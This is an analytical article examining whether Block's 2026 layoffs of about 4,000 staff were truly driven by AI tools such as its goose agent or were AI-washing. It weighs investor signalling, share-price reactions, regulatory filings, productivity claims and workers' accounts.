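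Malik's comparison has two weaknesses. He converts Adyen's results at about $1.08 to the euro, but the euro was worth more than that for most of 2025, so Adyen's dollar figures are probably a little low. He also doesn't say how he defines operating income for PayPal and Adyen. Adyen's usual headline measure is EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation and amortisation, and companies often publish adjusted figures that leave out one-off costs. If his figures for the rivals are adjusted, it would be fairer to use Block's adjusted operating income, which is $204,000 per employee. That narrows the gap with PayPal by more than a third but still leaves Block last.

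Block leads on gross profit per employee but trails on operating income per employee because its running costs are so high. They come to about $850,000 per employee, compared with under $400,000 at PayPal and about $250,000 at Adyen. Malik blames "a lack of operational discipline", and he may be partly right, but much of this money doesn't go to staff. Besides its bad loans, Block spent $2.27 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, which includes advertising, issuing Cash App cards and processing transfers between users. Another company might count some of these as direct costs, which would lower its gross profit but leave its operating income unchanged.

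Malik's own figures allow a rough calculation of how much of the gap surplus staff could explain. He estimates that $68 million would pay about 200 Block employees for a year, or $340,000 each. At that rate, the 4,200 jobs Block cut cost about $1.4 billion a year. Without that expense, operating income for 2025 would have been about $3.1 billion, or 30% of gross profit. Matching PayPal's 41% would have required about $4.2 billion. So even if every one of those jobs was unnecessary, they would account for only a little over half of the gap with PayPal.

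Operating income is still the better guide to whether a company spends too much, because it counts costs that gross profit leaves out. Block could raise its gross profit per employee by dismissing its customer support staff and paying an outside firm more to do the same work. Its headcount excludes the temporary workers and consultants it already uses. Block's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a planned cash bonus for top executives that depends on both gross profit and operating income.

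Neither measure can show that AI was the cause, though. Block's forecast implies adjusted operating income of about $533,000 per employee in 2026, nearly twice Malik's figures for PayPal and Adyen. Block would go from last place to first within a year, while still keeping a smaller share of its gross profit than either rival kept in 2025. This could happen because AI tools had taken over the work of the people laid off, or because much of that work was never needed. Block could also achieve it for a while by giving the remaining employees more work, which Ahuja acknowledged to Estrada would be necessary in the near term.

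## Were the cuts meant to show investors that Block was ready for AI?

In his New York Times essay, Zamost tries to explain why Dorsey cut more than 4,000 jobs at once in February 2026, rather than cutting Block's surplus staff in 2024 or 2025 or waiting to see how much work AI tools could take over. He argues that established technology companies face "immense pressure" to prove their AI credentials, and that Dorsey tends to bet heavily on early signs of a trend. If Zamost is right, the layoffs were partly a message to people outside Block.

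### Zamost's argument

Zamost asks whether AI now threatens the jobs themselves or whether Block's announcement was "a convenient and flashy new cover for typical corporate downsizing". He says nobody knows, "not even Block itself".

Zamost's evidence for this is Dorsey's admission to staff that some of the choices might be mistakes. But Dorsey was talking about which roles to cut. A manager can doubt that he picked the right people and still be sure why he is making cuts. Zamost's argument is stronger if he means that nobody yet knows whether AI can make up for the people who left.

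Zamost then considers why a company with such doubts would not move cautiously. Part of his answer is that engineers lead Silicon Valley. He calls some AI coding tools "a real game-changer", and thinks that an engineer who sees them transform his own work can easily conclude that AI will soon transform everyone else's. He also points out that Dorsey adopted Bitcoin early and closed his offices at the start of the pandemic before other companies did. In both cases, Zamost writes, Dorsey spotted a pattern, decided it was bound to continue and went "all in with conviction".

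This portrait makes deliberate AI-washing less likely, because it suggests that Dorsey believed the reason he gave.

Zamost also describes more ordinary causes. He blames Block's duplicated teams on turf wars between executives, which he thinks led the company to triple its headcount in four years. Dorsey has admitted the duplication but described it as his own mistake in designing the company. Zamost sees the layoffs of 2024, 2025 and early February 2026 as repairs to this damage. Former colleagues told him that the latest cuts shrank the policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles, which to him "reads like standard prioritization and cost management".

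Zamost describes Dorsey as a true believer in AI and the layoffs as routine cost-cutting, and he could be right about both. A chief executive's belief in AI might determine how far a company shrinks, while the managers who choose which jobs to cut get rid of roles they have wanted to drop for years. In that case, the belief in AI would explain the size of the cut, but not why a particular person in the policy team lost their job.

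Zamost's last argument is about companies that call themselves "AI first". As Tangermann summarises it, executives who make employees use AI, often against their will, may bring about the future they predict. For example, a company might tell ten designers to use an AI tool and then lay off four. The other six would have to rely on the tool to keep up, and the company could cite their heavy use of it as evidence that AI had replaced four people. But this would be good evidence only if the six produced as much work as the ten had, at the same quality.

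Zamost doubts that AI is equally useful for every kind of job, and writes that it can't handle all the roles he has heard Block is eliminating. Some of the AI failures he cites, such as useless email summaries and antisemitic chatbots, have little to do with the tools Block's engineers used.

### What Zamost was in a position to know

Some journalists and headline writers made the essay sound more certain than it is. Tangermann quotes the hedge in full, but under a headline in which an "insider" says Dorsey "isn't telling the real story". Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block ‘AI Layoffs’* calls the essay a "blow to Dorsey's narrative" and describes Zamost as suggesting that the layoffs were more about Dorsey trying to "prove [his] A.I. credentials" than about AI doing the work. Zamost wrote "their", meaning established technology companies, and Gizmodo changed it to "[his]". Zamost offered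 the pressure on the industry as one reason a company might not be cautious, but Gizmodo presented it as Dorsey's main motive.

Zamost worked at Square for five years and calls Dorsey "my old boss", so his account of how Dorsey makes decisions deserves some weight. But he left in 2020, before Block did most of the hiring he criticises and years before it built goose.

For the 2026 cuts he relies on former colleagues, and his old job may have affected which ones he heard from. He used to run policy and people (human resources), and his examples are policy and diversity roles. A former head of engineering might have heard about different cuts. Policy and diversity staff are also unlikely to make up much of the more than 4,000 people laid off. If his colleagues are right, Block cut some jobs for reasons that had little to do with AI, but we can't tell whether that was true of most of the cuts.

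### How a layoff can be a signal

Signalling means taking a costly, visible action partly to convince others of something about the company. Any company can say it uses AI well, so an action is more convincing if a company that was bluffing couldn't afford it.

Suppose investors add $2 billion to the value of any company that cuts 40% of its staff and credits AI. One company has AI tools that can do the work, so the cut costs it only $500 million in severance and disruption. Another has poor tools and needs all its employees, so the same cut would ruin its products and cost it $5 billion. Only the first company gains from the cut, so investors who see a company make one can infer that it probably didn't need the employees it cut.

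However, a company with useless AI tools and thousands of surplus employees could also make the cut for up to $500 million. It would gain just as much as a company with good tools, and investors would have trouble telling the two apart. By laying off 4,000 people at that cost, Dorsey gave investors good reason to believe he thought Block could manage without those workers. His critics mostly agree that it could. But investors had to rely on what he and Ahuja told them about whether AI made this possible.

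The best evidence that Block was signalling to investors would be records from before the announcement, such as emails or board papers, showing that leaders changed the size or date of the cut because of how they expected investors to react. None of the critics quoted here has produced such records, and the available evidence is circumstantial.

Dorsey clearly wanted investors to see Block as an AI company. The Journal's *World shares are mostly higher in a week dominated by AI news* quotes his letter to shareholders, in which he wrote that Block would be "significantly more valuable as a smaller, faster, intelligence-native company". According to Gizmodo, he told Wired that he wanted Block "to feel like a mini AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can). But a chief executive who sincerely believed these things would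 also tell his investors.

Block drew more attention to the cuts by announcing them alongside its annual results, but it had an ordinary reason to do so, because it was also giving investors a new 2026 forecast that depended on the smaller workforce.

DL News reported that the 2026 layoffs were the first that Block had attributed to AI. When the company cut 931 jobs in March 2025, Dorsey told staff that he was not replacing people with AI, according to Layoffcheck's *Block Layoffs*, a page that compiles news reports and official notices. He attributed 391 of those cuts to strategy, 460 to performance and 80 to removing managers. AI was already a popular explanation for layoffs by then, so his denial suggests that he doesn't blame AI whenever he needs an excuse. It also supports his claim that something had changed by 2026.

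But Gizmodo points out that he blamed poor performance for the cuts that began in early February 2026, when the AI tools he later credited were already available. Within three weeks he was citing AI instead. He may have been dealing with two separate problems, or decided that AI was a better explanation for the later cut, which was four times as large.

### The Citrini scenario and the share price

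Investors were already nervous about AI that week. A few days before Block's announcement, a small firm called Citrini Research published a newsletter essay describing a future in which AI causes mass unemployment. The essay spread widely and share prices tumbled, according to a Bloomberg report that The Star reprinted.

Block's layoffs then seemed to fit part of the scenario. Daily Maverick called them "exactly the dynamic foreseen by Citrini", because a profitable company had decided it could do without much of its staff. The financial firm Citadel had disputed the scenario.

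The essay can't have prompted the layoffs, because Block could hardly have planned the departure of 4,000 people in several countries, team by team, in a few days. Dorsey may have had time to adjust how he presented the decision, but the essay's main effect was probably on his audience. Investors were trying to work out which companies AI would hurt, and Dorsey told them that Block would benefit.

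News reports put the jump in Block's share price at anything from 15% to 24%, partly because journalists looked at different times. These are the main movements:

| Period | Change in Block's share price |
|---|---|
| Thursday 26 February, before the announcement | up 5%, closing at $54.53 |
| Thursday evening, after-hours trading | up more than 23% from that close at one point |
| Friday 27 February, at the close | up 16.8% from Thursday's close, to $63.70 |

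The Journal reported Thursday's gain, SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) gave the after-hours figure, and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) gave Friday's close. Far fewer people trade after hours, so those prices tend to be less reliable. Daily Maverick's figure of a 24% jump "in a single session" is too high, because the shares had lost more than a quarter of their after-hours gain by Friday's close. They still rose sharply on a day when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.4%.

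Bloomberg reported that Block's shares had fallen roughly 40% since the beginning of 2025, and Friday's jump recovered only about a quarter of that loss. So Dorsey had a reason to impress investors. Bloomberg attributed the decline to an unwieldy business and said it had nothing to do with AI. If so, a lack of AI credentials had not driven investors away, though good credentials might still have won them back.

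Malik thinks the market "wasn't rewarding his AI narrative. It was rewarding the cut." The size of the rise is consistent with this. Fortune described Block as a $41 billion company in April, and a 17% rise for a company of about that size is worth roughly $6 billion. Based on Malik's estimate of what an employee costs, the job cuts would save Block about $1.4 billion a year before tax. A little over four years of those savings would equal the whole increase.

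But investors would value those savings only if they thought Block could keep its customers and keep growing with 6,000 people. They might have thought so because they believed in the AI tools, or because they had always considered Block overstaffed. Either belief would raise the share price, so we can't tell from the price which one they held.

Investors were also reacting to Block's quarterly results, which were announced at the same time (Newsday, 2026). The results alone don't seem enough to explain the jump in the share price. According to SiliconANGLE, adjusted earnings were 65 cents a share, one cent more than analysts expected, and revenue was slightly below their forecasts. Gross profit had grown 24%, though, and Block had raised its 2026 forecast, partly because of the layoffs.

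Block's shares fell after two earlier rounds of layoffs, which counts against Malik's claim that Wall Street "loves nothing more than job cuts". According to Layoffcheck, they fell 4.7% the day after Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024, and 3.7% the day after the cut in March 2025. The 2026 cut was about four times as large and came with a higher profit forecast, so comparing it with the earlier cuts doesn't show whether citing AI changed how investors reacted.

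Other companies' shares are a better clue to whether investors believed Dorsey's explanation. Briefing.com reported that Block's news weighed heavily on asset managers that day, because investors worried that these firms had too much money in traditional software companies. Traders would have had little reason to sell shares in asset managers if they had thought Block was only shedding surplus staff, so some of them evidently took Dorsey's explanation seriously. But a British mortgage firm had collapsed and a report had shown higher inflation than economists expected, which could also have pushed the shares down. Traders also knew no more about Block's internal tools than its critics did, so their reaction doesn't show whether the explanation was true.

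The rise in Block's share price doesn't show what Dorsey intended either. He may have expected investors to approve, but they would have pushed up the shares whether or not he made the cuts to please them. The rise may matter more for its effect on other chief executives. Tech Brew (2026) reported a view that Dorsey had given them cover to make bigger cuts.

### What Block told shareholders and regulators

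In Block's shareholder letter, Dorsey named AI as the reason for the layoffs, and he repeated this almost word for word on the earnings call. But in item 2.05 of its 8-K, which covers restructuring costs, the company referred to its organisational structure and strategic priorities, not to AI.

The explanations Block gave investors and regulators don't conflict, though a suspicious reader might conclude that it told investors an exciting story and regulators the truth. Item 2.05 asks for the circumstances that led to a plan, so Block could have mentioned AI there. But Dorsey said that AI tools and "smaller and flatter teams" were changing the company together, and flatter teams are a change of organisational structure.

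Lawyers also prefer stock phrases in these filings because someone may later challenge a specific cause, and the company gains nothing by naming one. They would probably have left AI out even if Dorsey's explanation was true, so the omission is very weak evidence against him.

Dorsey was also legally limited in what he could write in the shareholder letter, because American law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts, in letters as well as official forms. The law gives some protection to forecasts, but "We're already seeing it internally" is a claim about the present. However, the claim is so vague that it would be hard to prove false.

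Employers in New York have also said little about AI on official forms. Since March 2025, the state has asked companies reporting large layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed the layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The article suggests that AI may not be causing mass layoffs there or employers may not be reporting it. They may be unsure whether they have to answer, or whether the question covers any contributing cause or only a sole cause.

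Malik compares the shareholder letter with Dorsey's note to staff, which was all in lower case. He quotes the blogger John Gruber, who called the difference "a telling sign about who he respects". Dorsey may respect investors more, but he gave both groups the same reason for the layoffs. If he had invented the AI explanation for investors, he would have had less need to use it with employees, who could see for themselves what the tools did. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he posted the note publicly and knew investors would read it too.

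### The replies from Ahuja and McElheran

Ahuja denied that the layoffs were a sudden reaction to market pressure. "This is a two-year journey for us," she told Estrada, adding that it "was not an overnight decision". A two-year journey would have begun in early 2024, before that summer's reorganisation and before Block began using goose internally.

Dorsey's account has a shorter timescale. According to Fortune, he has said that the decision reached a tipping point in December 2025, about two months before the announcement, when he and other leaders tried the latest AI tools over the holidays and found them much more powerful. He also told Wired that something "really shifted in December".

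The two accounts are compatible if Block spent two years reorganising and adopting AI, and then decided on the layoffs quickly. But in that case Ahuja's reply doesn't fully answer Zamost, who thinks that pressure to look ready for AI made companies less cautious. That pressure could have affected a decision made in two months, however long the preparation had taken. Dorsey's timeline does help Block, though, because it puts the start of the decision well before the Citrini panic.

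Ahuja also said that Block acted "from a position of strength". Block's results bear this out, with gross profit growing by 24%, but they don't rule out signalling. A growing company can more easily present a 40% staff cut to investors as a sign of confidence than a struggling company can.

Kristina McElheran, who teaches management at the University of Toronto Scarborough, offered a different defence in the Bloomberg article. She said a company that needs everyone to understand a new direction sometimes has to do "something really big and irreversible, like burning the apocryphal boat". She was referring to the story of a commander who burns his ships so that his soldiers can't retreat.

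In a company, the retreat would be a return to the old way of working. If Block had kept all its staff and asked them to redesign their jobs around AI, managers who disliked the idea could have waited for Dorsey to lose interest, and teams could have kept working by hand when the tools were awkward. With 4,000 fewer people, they can't easily do either. The layoffs would then help cause the change as well as respond to it.

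McElheran includes "the market" among the people she wants to convince, along with employees, partners and customers, so she accepts that such a cut may be a signal to investors. She also thinks that signal can be sensible. She and Zamost could therefore agree about why Block made such a dramatic cut and disagree only about whether it was wise.

Her argument is about what companies sometimes need to do, though, and it doesn't show whether Block needed to do it or whether 4,000 was the right number of layoffs. A company that commits itself to the wrong plan will regret making it hard to turn back. Brady (2026), in *3 questions every CEO needs to ask*, gives the example of Musk, who fired many people at Twitter and then hired some of them back. Block has also left itself some room to change course. Ahuja told Estrada that there was no hard cap on headcount and that Block would keep hiring in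 areas such as sales and AI engineering.

Brady also quotes the leadership expert Stephen Miles, who called the layoffs "exceptionally executed" and took Dorsey's self-belief as a sign that he was being "brutally honest". Zamost, who is much more critical, also describes Dorsey as a man of conviction. Dorsey's self-belief is some evidence that he meant what he said, but neither Miles nor Zamost gives much reason to think he was right.

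### A signal can be sincere

Dorsey could have believed that AI let Block run with far fewer people and also hoped that investors would admire him for acting on it. According to Gizmodo, when Wired asked him whether the layoffs were AI-washing, he called them "proactive" and said that AI tools were "presenting a future that entirely changes how a company is structured". He could have said this because he believed it, because he wanted investors to think that Block was ahead of other companies, or both.

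How much the signal mattered depends on what Block would have done if nobody outside the company had been watching. Suppose its leaders privately thought they needed 7,000 people but chose 6,000 to impress investors. About 3,200 of the job losses would then reflect what they thought the company needed, and the other 1,000 would be meant to impress investors. If they would have chosen 6,000 anyway, the wish to impress investors might have affected only the date and wording of the announcement.

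Dorsey would be guilty of AI-washing over those 1,000 jobs if he said AI had made them unnecessary when he didn't believe it, but not merely because he enjoyed the praise.

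## Could AI tools do the work of the people who left?

Dorsey told shareholders that a much smaller team using Block's AI tools "can do more and do it better". Block published little that would let an outsider check this. Ahuja offered one statistic about engineers and a few examples, and Dorsey later described how he and his team decided on a staff of just under 6,000. Several workers have given accounts that suggest otherwise about the tools.

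### What goose does

Block's main tool, goose, is an agent, which means it uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. As Estrada explains in Fortune, goose sits on top of language models, which other companies can supply. A caption in the same article wrongly called goose a "custom LLM" (large language model).

Suppose an engineer at Square asks goose to find out why some receipts show the wrong sales tax. goose sends the request to a language model, along with a list of available tools, such as ones for searching files or running tests. The model might reply with an instruction to search the code for the tax calculation. goose runs the search and returns the result, and the next instruction might be to change a line and run the tests. This continues until the tests pass or the engineer steps in. goose connects to other software through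 the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to tools and data, so it can also draft emails or automate office tasks in the same way.

The model does most of the difficult work, so goose improves whenever Block connects it to a better one. Block's tools could therefore plausibly have improved suddenly, even if Block had changed nothing else. But other companies could use the same models and, since goose is open source, the same agent. If these tools made 4,000 people unnecessary at Block, similar companies should have been able to make similar cuts.

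News reports in February said that goose saved engineers eight to ten hours a week and that, as of September 2025, it was on track to save 25% of employees' time across the company that year. If Block could have converted all of that time into job cuts, it would have needed about 7,650 people to do the same work, well above the 6,000 or so it kept. In practice it would have needed more, because an employee who saves a quarter of their time still has other work to do. Dorsey can defend the larger cut only if the tools improved a lot after September, and he says they did.

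### What 40% more code means

In Block's prepared remarks for the earnings call, Ahuja said that "production code shipped per engineer" had risen by more than 40% since September. Production code is code that runs in the live product. In the Fortune interview a week later, the figure appeared as an improvement in developer productivity, which is a much broader claim.

An engineer can ship more code without being more productive. Ahuja did not tell analysts whether Block counts lines of code or the number of changes, and AI tools can increase both without giving customers anything more. The figure also leaves out the time engineers spend reviewing the code and fixing faults that appear later. If designers and product managers start using AI to ship small changes themselves, code per engineer could go up even if the engineers' own work hasn't changed.

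Monthly figures would help test Dorsey's account. If the tools became much better in December, most of the increase should have come after that.

Even a real 40% rise in productivity would not be enough to explain the layoffs. If each engineer produced 1.4 times as much, Block could maintain its engineering output with 29% fewer engineers. It cut 41% of its workforce, so each remaining person has to produce 1.7 times as much to keep output the same. Dorsey also promised that the smaller team would do more than before.

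Writing code is only part of building a product. Suppose a new Cash App feature takes ten weeks: four to write the code and six to decide what to build, design it, check it with lawyers and test it. If AI halves the coding time, the feature still takes eight weeks. The same applies to Ahuja's other example, the credit-risk model that Block built in a fraction of the quarter it would usually take. Staff still have to check that the model doesn't turn away good customers or approve people who won't repay, and it takes time to find out whether borrowers repay.

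Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, thinks coding tools do let smaller teams ship more. Even Zamost, who doubts that AI could handle all the jobs Block was cutting, calls some of these tools a game-changer for engineers.

But a company whose engineers become more productive can also keep them and build more. If software becomes cheaper to make, companies may well want more of it. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology is cautiously optimistic about future demand for software engineers, and says that stories of AI-driven mass layoffs in software, including Block's, "seem to be classic 'AI washing'". Block chose to employ fewer people, and Ahuja's figure doesn't explain why.

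### Jobs outside engineering

Block also employed people in customer support, compliance, sales, design and management, and Ahuja gave no comparable figure for any of them. Josh Bersin, a human-resources industry analyst, guesses in *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026) that many of the lost jobs were in support. If he is right, a rise in code per engineer doesn't show that AI could do the work of many of the people who left. Block would need to show how many customer queries AI now resolves, and how well.

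Bersin also estimates that an AI agent replacing an outsourced call-centre worker who costs $35,000 a year would cost $15,000 to $20,000, not counting training and maintenance. So a company could save money by replacing support staff with AI, but much less than the wages it no longer pays.

Faster engineering can create work for other people. Vinny Costa, a software engineer at a large gaming company until the end of 2025, told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that AI coding tools saved engineers time but added to the workload of managers and analysts. They had more decisions to make and more meetings to hold because the engineers were producing more. Block could easily have the same problem, since compliance staff have more features to check when engineers build lending features faster.

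Ahuja was more careful about this on the earnings call than Dorsey was in his shareholder letter. She said that some of the automation was at an early stage and told analysts that its long-term impact would "depend on thoughtful implementation at scale".

### Did the tools change in December?

Wired asked Dorsey whether the layoffs were AI-washing, and he talked about the future that AI tools were making possible. But he said the decision came from "looking deeply at what the tools can do now" when Wired asked whether he had overhired, Gizmodo reports.

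He also said that in December, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 went from being good at "greenfield" products, meaning software written from scratch, to being good at much larger bodies of code. This would matter for Block because its engineers spend much of their time on code that has built up since 2009. A tool that can write a new app quickly may still be of little use for safely changing an old payments system.

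But neither of those models was out in December. Anthropic and OpenAI released them on the same day, 5 February 2026. This is how the dates fit together:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2; Block's leaders try AI tools over the holidays |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 and OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
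| About 5 February or later | Block's leaders begin planning the layoffs |
| 7 February | Bloomberg reports that up to 10% of staff may lose their jobs |
| 26 February | Dorsey announces the layoffs |

Dorsey probably tried the earlier models in December and then named the ones he was using when he spoke to Wired. He told the same story about December on the Sequoia podcast without naming any models, and he also said there that AI coding tools arrived in 2024 before correcting himself to 2025. Angelo reported that the economist Anton Korinek agreed AI had advanced rapidly in the few months before the layoffs. So naming the wrong models isn't good evidence that Dorsey made up the change.

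How well Block could have tested the tools depends on which models Dorsey relied on. Block had about two months' experience with the December models and three weeks with the ones he named. Neither period is long enough to learn whether a much smaller staff can maintain the systems that move customers' money.

The dates also help assess Gizmodo's objection that Dorsey already had these tools in early February, when he blamed job cuts on poor performance. Mascarenhas and Mason described those cuts as an efficiency push. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that they were part of the annual reviews, like many of the company's earlier cuts.

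Gizmodo's objection is weak if it refers to the models that Dorsey named. They had been available for only two days when news of the early February cuts came out, and managers must have started the reviews before the models were released. The objection is stronger against his claim about December. Dorsey said Block's leaders came back from the holidays convinced that AI had changed what the company should look like, but weeks later Block was still choosing whom to dismiss based on individual performance. Most likely, the leaders had not yet turned their conviction into a plan. The early February cuts therefore suggest that AI began to affect Block's staffing decisions late, but not that it played no part in the decision of 26 February.

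### How Block's leaders chose the number

Dorsey gave his fullest account of the decision to lay off staff in Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast that also featured Roelof Botha, a Sequoia partner on Block's board. Dorsey's leadership team agreed that a company built from scratch with the new tools would be smaller.

They then worked out the minimum number of people Block would need to keep its services running all the time, to comply with the law and satisfy its regulators, and to grow, meet its commitments to investors and rebuild itself around AI. The total was roughly the number Dorsey announced, including what he called "some buffer in case we made mistakes". He added that they did make mistakes. The process took under three weeks.

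This broadly fits Ahuja's statement that there was no percentage target from the top. However, she told Estrada that leaders across the company built the plans, while Dorsey said he kept the group involved "very, very tight". Both could be true if the group included the head of each function but few of the people below them. In that case, the people deciding which jobs Block needed may not have known in detail what those jobs involved. Botha said the plan changed over the three weeks as managers and directors gave feedback, so it got at least some scrutiny.

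As in the earlier example of the team of ten, asking for the minimum doesn't separate jobs that AI had taken over from jobs that were already surplus. It also cuts jobs whose work Block was willing to go without, which may include the policy and diversity roles that Zamost heard about.

Block could instead have started by measuring how much of the work AI could do. Suppose a team of 20 handles 1,000 disputed payments a week, and in a trial AI resolves 400 of them correctly without help. If the other 600 are no harder than average, 12 people can handle them, and AI can do the work of the other eight. Block may have run trials like this during the 18 months it had been using goose, but neither Dorsey nor Ahuja has described one. Three weeks was too short to test the tools on every kind of job Block was about to cut, though it was long enough to ask managers for estimates.

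### What the workers said

Current and former Block workers told The Guardian, in an article published on 8 March, that AI could not do their jobs. They knew those jobs far better than Dorsey could. But they also had an interest in believing they were hard to replace, and workers who talk to a newspaper after mass layoffs are unlikely to be typical.

Their claim could also be true without contradicting Dorsey's, which doesn't require AI to do anyone's whole job. If AI can do four tenths of the work in each of ten jobs, it can't replace any single worker, but six people using it might be able to do everything the ten used to do. So the workers' claim is stronger evidence against AI taking over whole roles than against a smaller team using AI to do the same work. Testing the second possibility would require asking the people who stayed whether they were keeping up.

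Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Block, said the company offered her a 75% raise to stay, or 90% including a one-time bonus, according to Gizmodo. She left anyway and wrote on LinkedIn that she had watched the company "discard half of my peers and double my pay", which she called "shameful and dehumanizing".

Gizmodo infers that Block would save little on its payroll if other employees got similar offers. It would save nothing if the people who left had earned about the same on average as those who stayed. Block kept about 6,000 of its 10,205 people, so a 70% raise for everyone who stayed would use up all the savings on pay. But Block's forecast for 2026 relied on a smaller cost base, so the company can't have planned to give everyone a raise like that. Takeda said she didn't know what others were offered.

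The offer she received shows that Block badly wanted to keep at least one data scientist and didn't think AI could simply replace her. She was not among the people whose work AI had supposedly taken over. The offer doesn't show that the tools were weak, since a data scientist who can do the work of two people with AI is worth paying more. Block may also have feared that its best people would resign after seeing so many colleagues lose their jobs.

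*She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Debbie O'Brien, who worked on goose, was laid off only weeks after she joined. Her role was to help developers use AI agents in their work. It would be odd to say that AI had taken over this job just as Block was asking everyone to rely on AI. More likely, Block's leaders thought the company could do without the role.

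O'Brien's dismissal also suggests that the managers who hired her did not know a 40% cut was coming, which fits Dorsey's account of a quick decision by a small group. She is not a critic of AI tools. In a video about losing her job, she described her team as "on the bleeding edge" and said it had built automations that could produce release notes and videos in minutes.

These accounts come from a few people out of more than 10,000, and Takeda and O'Brien both had technical jobs. The accounts can show that Block's explanation doesn't fit every case, but not how many cases it fits.

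### Cutting jobs before the system was ready

On the podcast, Dorsey said other executives were wrong to think of AI mainly as a way to make each employee more productive. "I don't think this is a productivity thing," he said. "I think it's a structural thing." If he means this, Ahuja's figure for code per engineer is not the main reason for the layoffs, even though it is the main evidence Block offered for them.

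Dorsey argues that companies have layers of managers mostly to pass information up and down. Block's employees work remotely, so almost everything they do leaves a record, such as a message, document, piece of code or recorded meeting. He wants an AI system to draw on all these records, so that anyone can ask it what is happening in the company instead of waiting for a manager to tell them. He said there were then at most about five layers between him and any employee, and that he wanted two or three by the end of the year.

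A flatter structure can't account for most of the cut by itself. If each manager at Block had eight people reporting to them, a company of 10,205 would have had about 1,300 managers. Laying off all of them would have accounted for less than a third of the 4,200 lost jobs. Dorsey also planned to keep some managers as "player-coaches", who teach others while doing the same work themselves. AI might remove other jobs that are mostly coordination, but he didn't say how many there were.

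After Block had announced the layoffs, Dorsey said that it was "early in" building the system, and that getting its AI models of the company and its customers to make reliable predictions was "still right now very much a research bet".

This is the best evidence that the layoffs were at least partly anticipatory, because it comes from Dorsey himself, who had a strong reason to make the tools sound ready. Brett Horn, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, took a similar view on the day of the announcement. According to Estrada, he wrote that the long-term effect of "betting on AI productivity gains" was uncertain, and he kept his estimate of the shares' value at $83.

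Dorsey was fairly open about this with Wired and on the podcast, but less so in his shareholder letter, where he wrote that Block was "already seeing it internally". That was true of engineers, who were shipping more code. If he meant that AI could already make up for 4,000 people across the whole company, he had not shown it, and his later remarks suggest he didn't know whether it could. This supports the critics who say he exaggerated, although they can't say by how much without a breakdown of the lost jobs.

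The claim that AI played no part in the layoffs is less plausible. Block had used its own agent for about 18 months, its engineers were shipping more code, and its leaders began planning the cuts soon after trying tools that even some critics found impressive. Lima wrote that Dorsey was not acting because of AI. He would have to explain why Block went from cutting up to 10% of its staff to cutting 41% in under three weeks. But Dorsey could make a stronger case by naming one large team whose work AI had taken over by February.

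## How often do companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes?

Block hasn't said which jobs AI took over, so its critics have relied on evidence about other companies. Gizmodo, for example, supported its doubts about Dorsey with a remark by Sam Altman, a survey of executives and a statistic on job losses in 2025. The critics reason that if most companies that blame AI for layoffs are AI-washing, Block probably is too.

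Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many companies do this. Altman introduced his remark with "I don't know what the exact percentage is", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*. In the same interview, with CNBC-TV18, he said he expected AI's effect on jobs to "begin to be palpable" over the next few years. His company sells AI to many employers, so he may know more than most people about how they use it. But he also has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI, and Rogelberg quotes no examples from him.

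### A suspicion about overhiring

The critics' main charge against Block resembles a suspicion in Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), a briefing the forecasting firm published seven weeks before the layoffs. Ben May, the firm's director of global macro research, suspected that some companies were "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story" by pointing to technology instead of past overhiring, NewsNation reported. Angelo's Fortune article about Block later presented this suspicion as something Oxford Economics "found" about "many" layoffs.

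According to the briefing described in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), US employers gave AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total, and market and economic conditions as the reason for 245,000. The figures come from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, an outplacement firm that counts announced layoffs. They show that companies seldom blamed AI in 2025, but not that those that did were wrong.

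Gizmodo's statistic, that companies attributed less than 1% of 2025's job losses to AI, has the same weakness. It is lower than 4.5% because it seems to use a much larger total. Between 1.5 million and 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs each month, so the 55,000 losses attributed to AI are about 0.3% of the yearly total.

Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and generally it wasn't. The firm added that this could change quickly. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought it was already changing in the United States. According to Rogelberg, Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity rose 2.7% in 2025 and attributed part of the increase to AI.

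Oxford Economics thought companies had a motive to blame AI, because doing so "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or overhiring. Martha Gimbel, head of the Yale Budget Lab research centre, told Fortune that companies were using AI to explain away poor margins and revenue. Her explanation doesn't fit Block, whose gross profit was growing by 24%, but overhiring might explain its layoffs.

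Later evidence suggests that investors often don't reward companies for citing AI when they cut jobs. A Financial Times analysis from August 2026, cited by the Irish Times, found that fewer than half of AI-related job cut announcements in the past year lifted the company's share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. But an executive planning layoffs in February could not have known this, so may still have expected investors to approve.

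### What executives say about their own companies

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who study how companies use AI, surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide and published the results in Harvard Business Review. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, reports that 39% had made low to moderate reductions in headcount in anticipation of AI and 21% had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people. Summarising the finding, The Star called AI-related cuts "almost entirely anticipatory".

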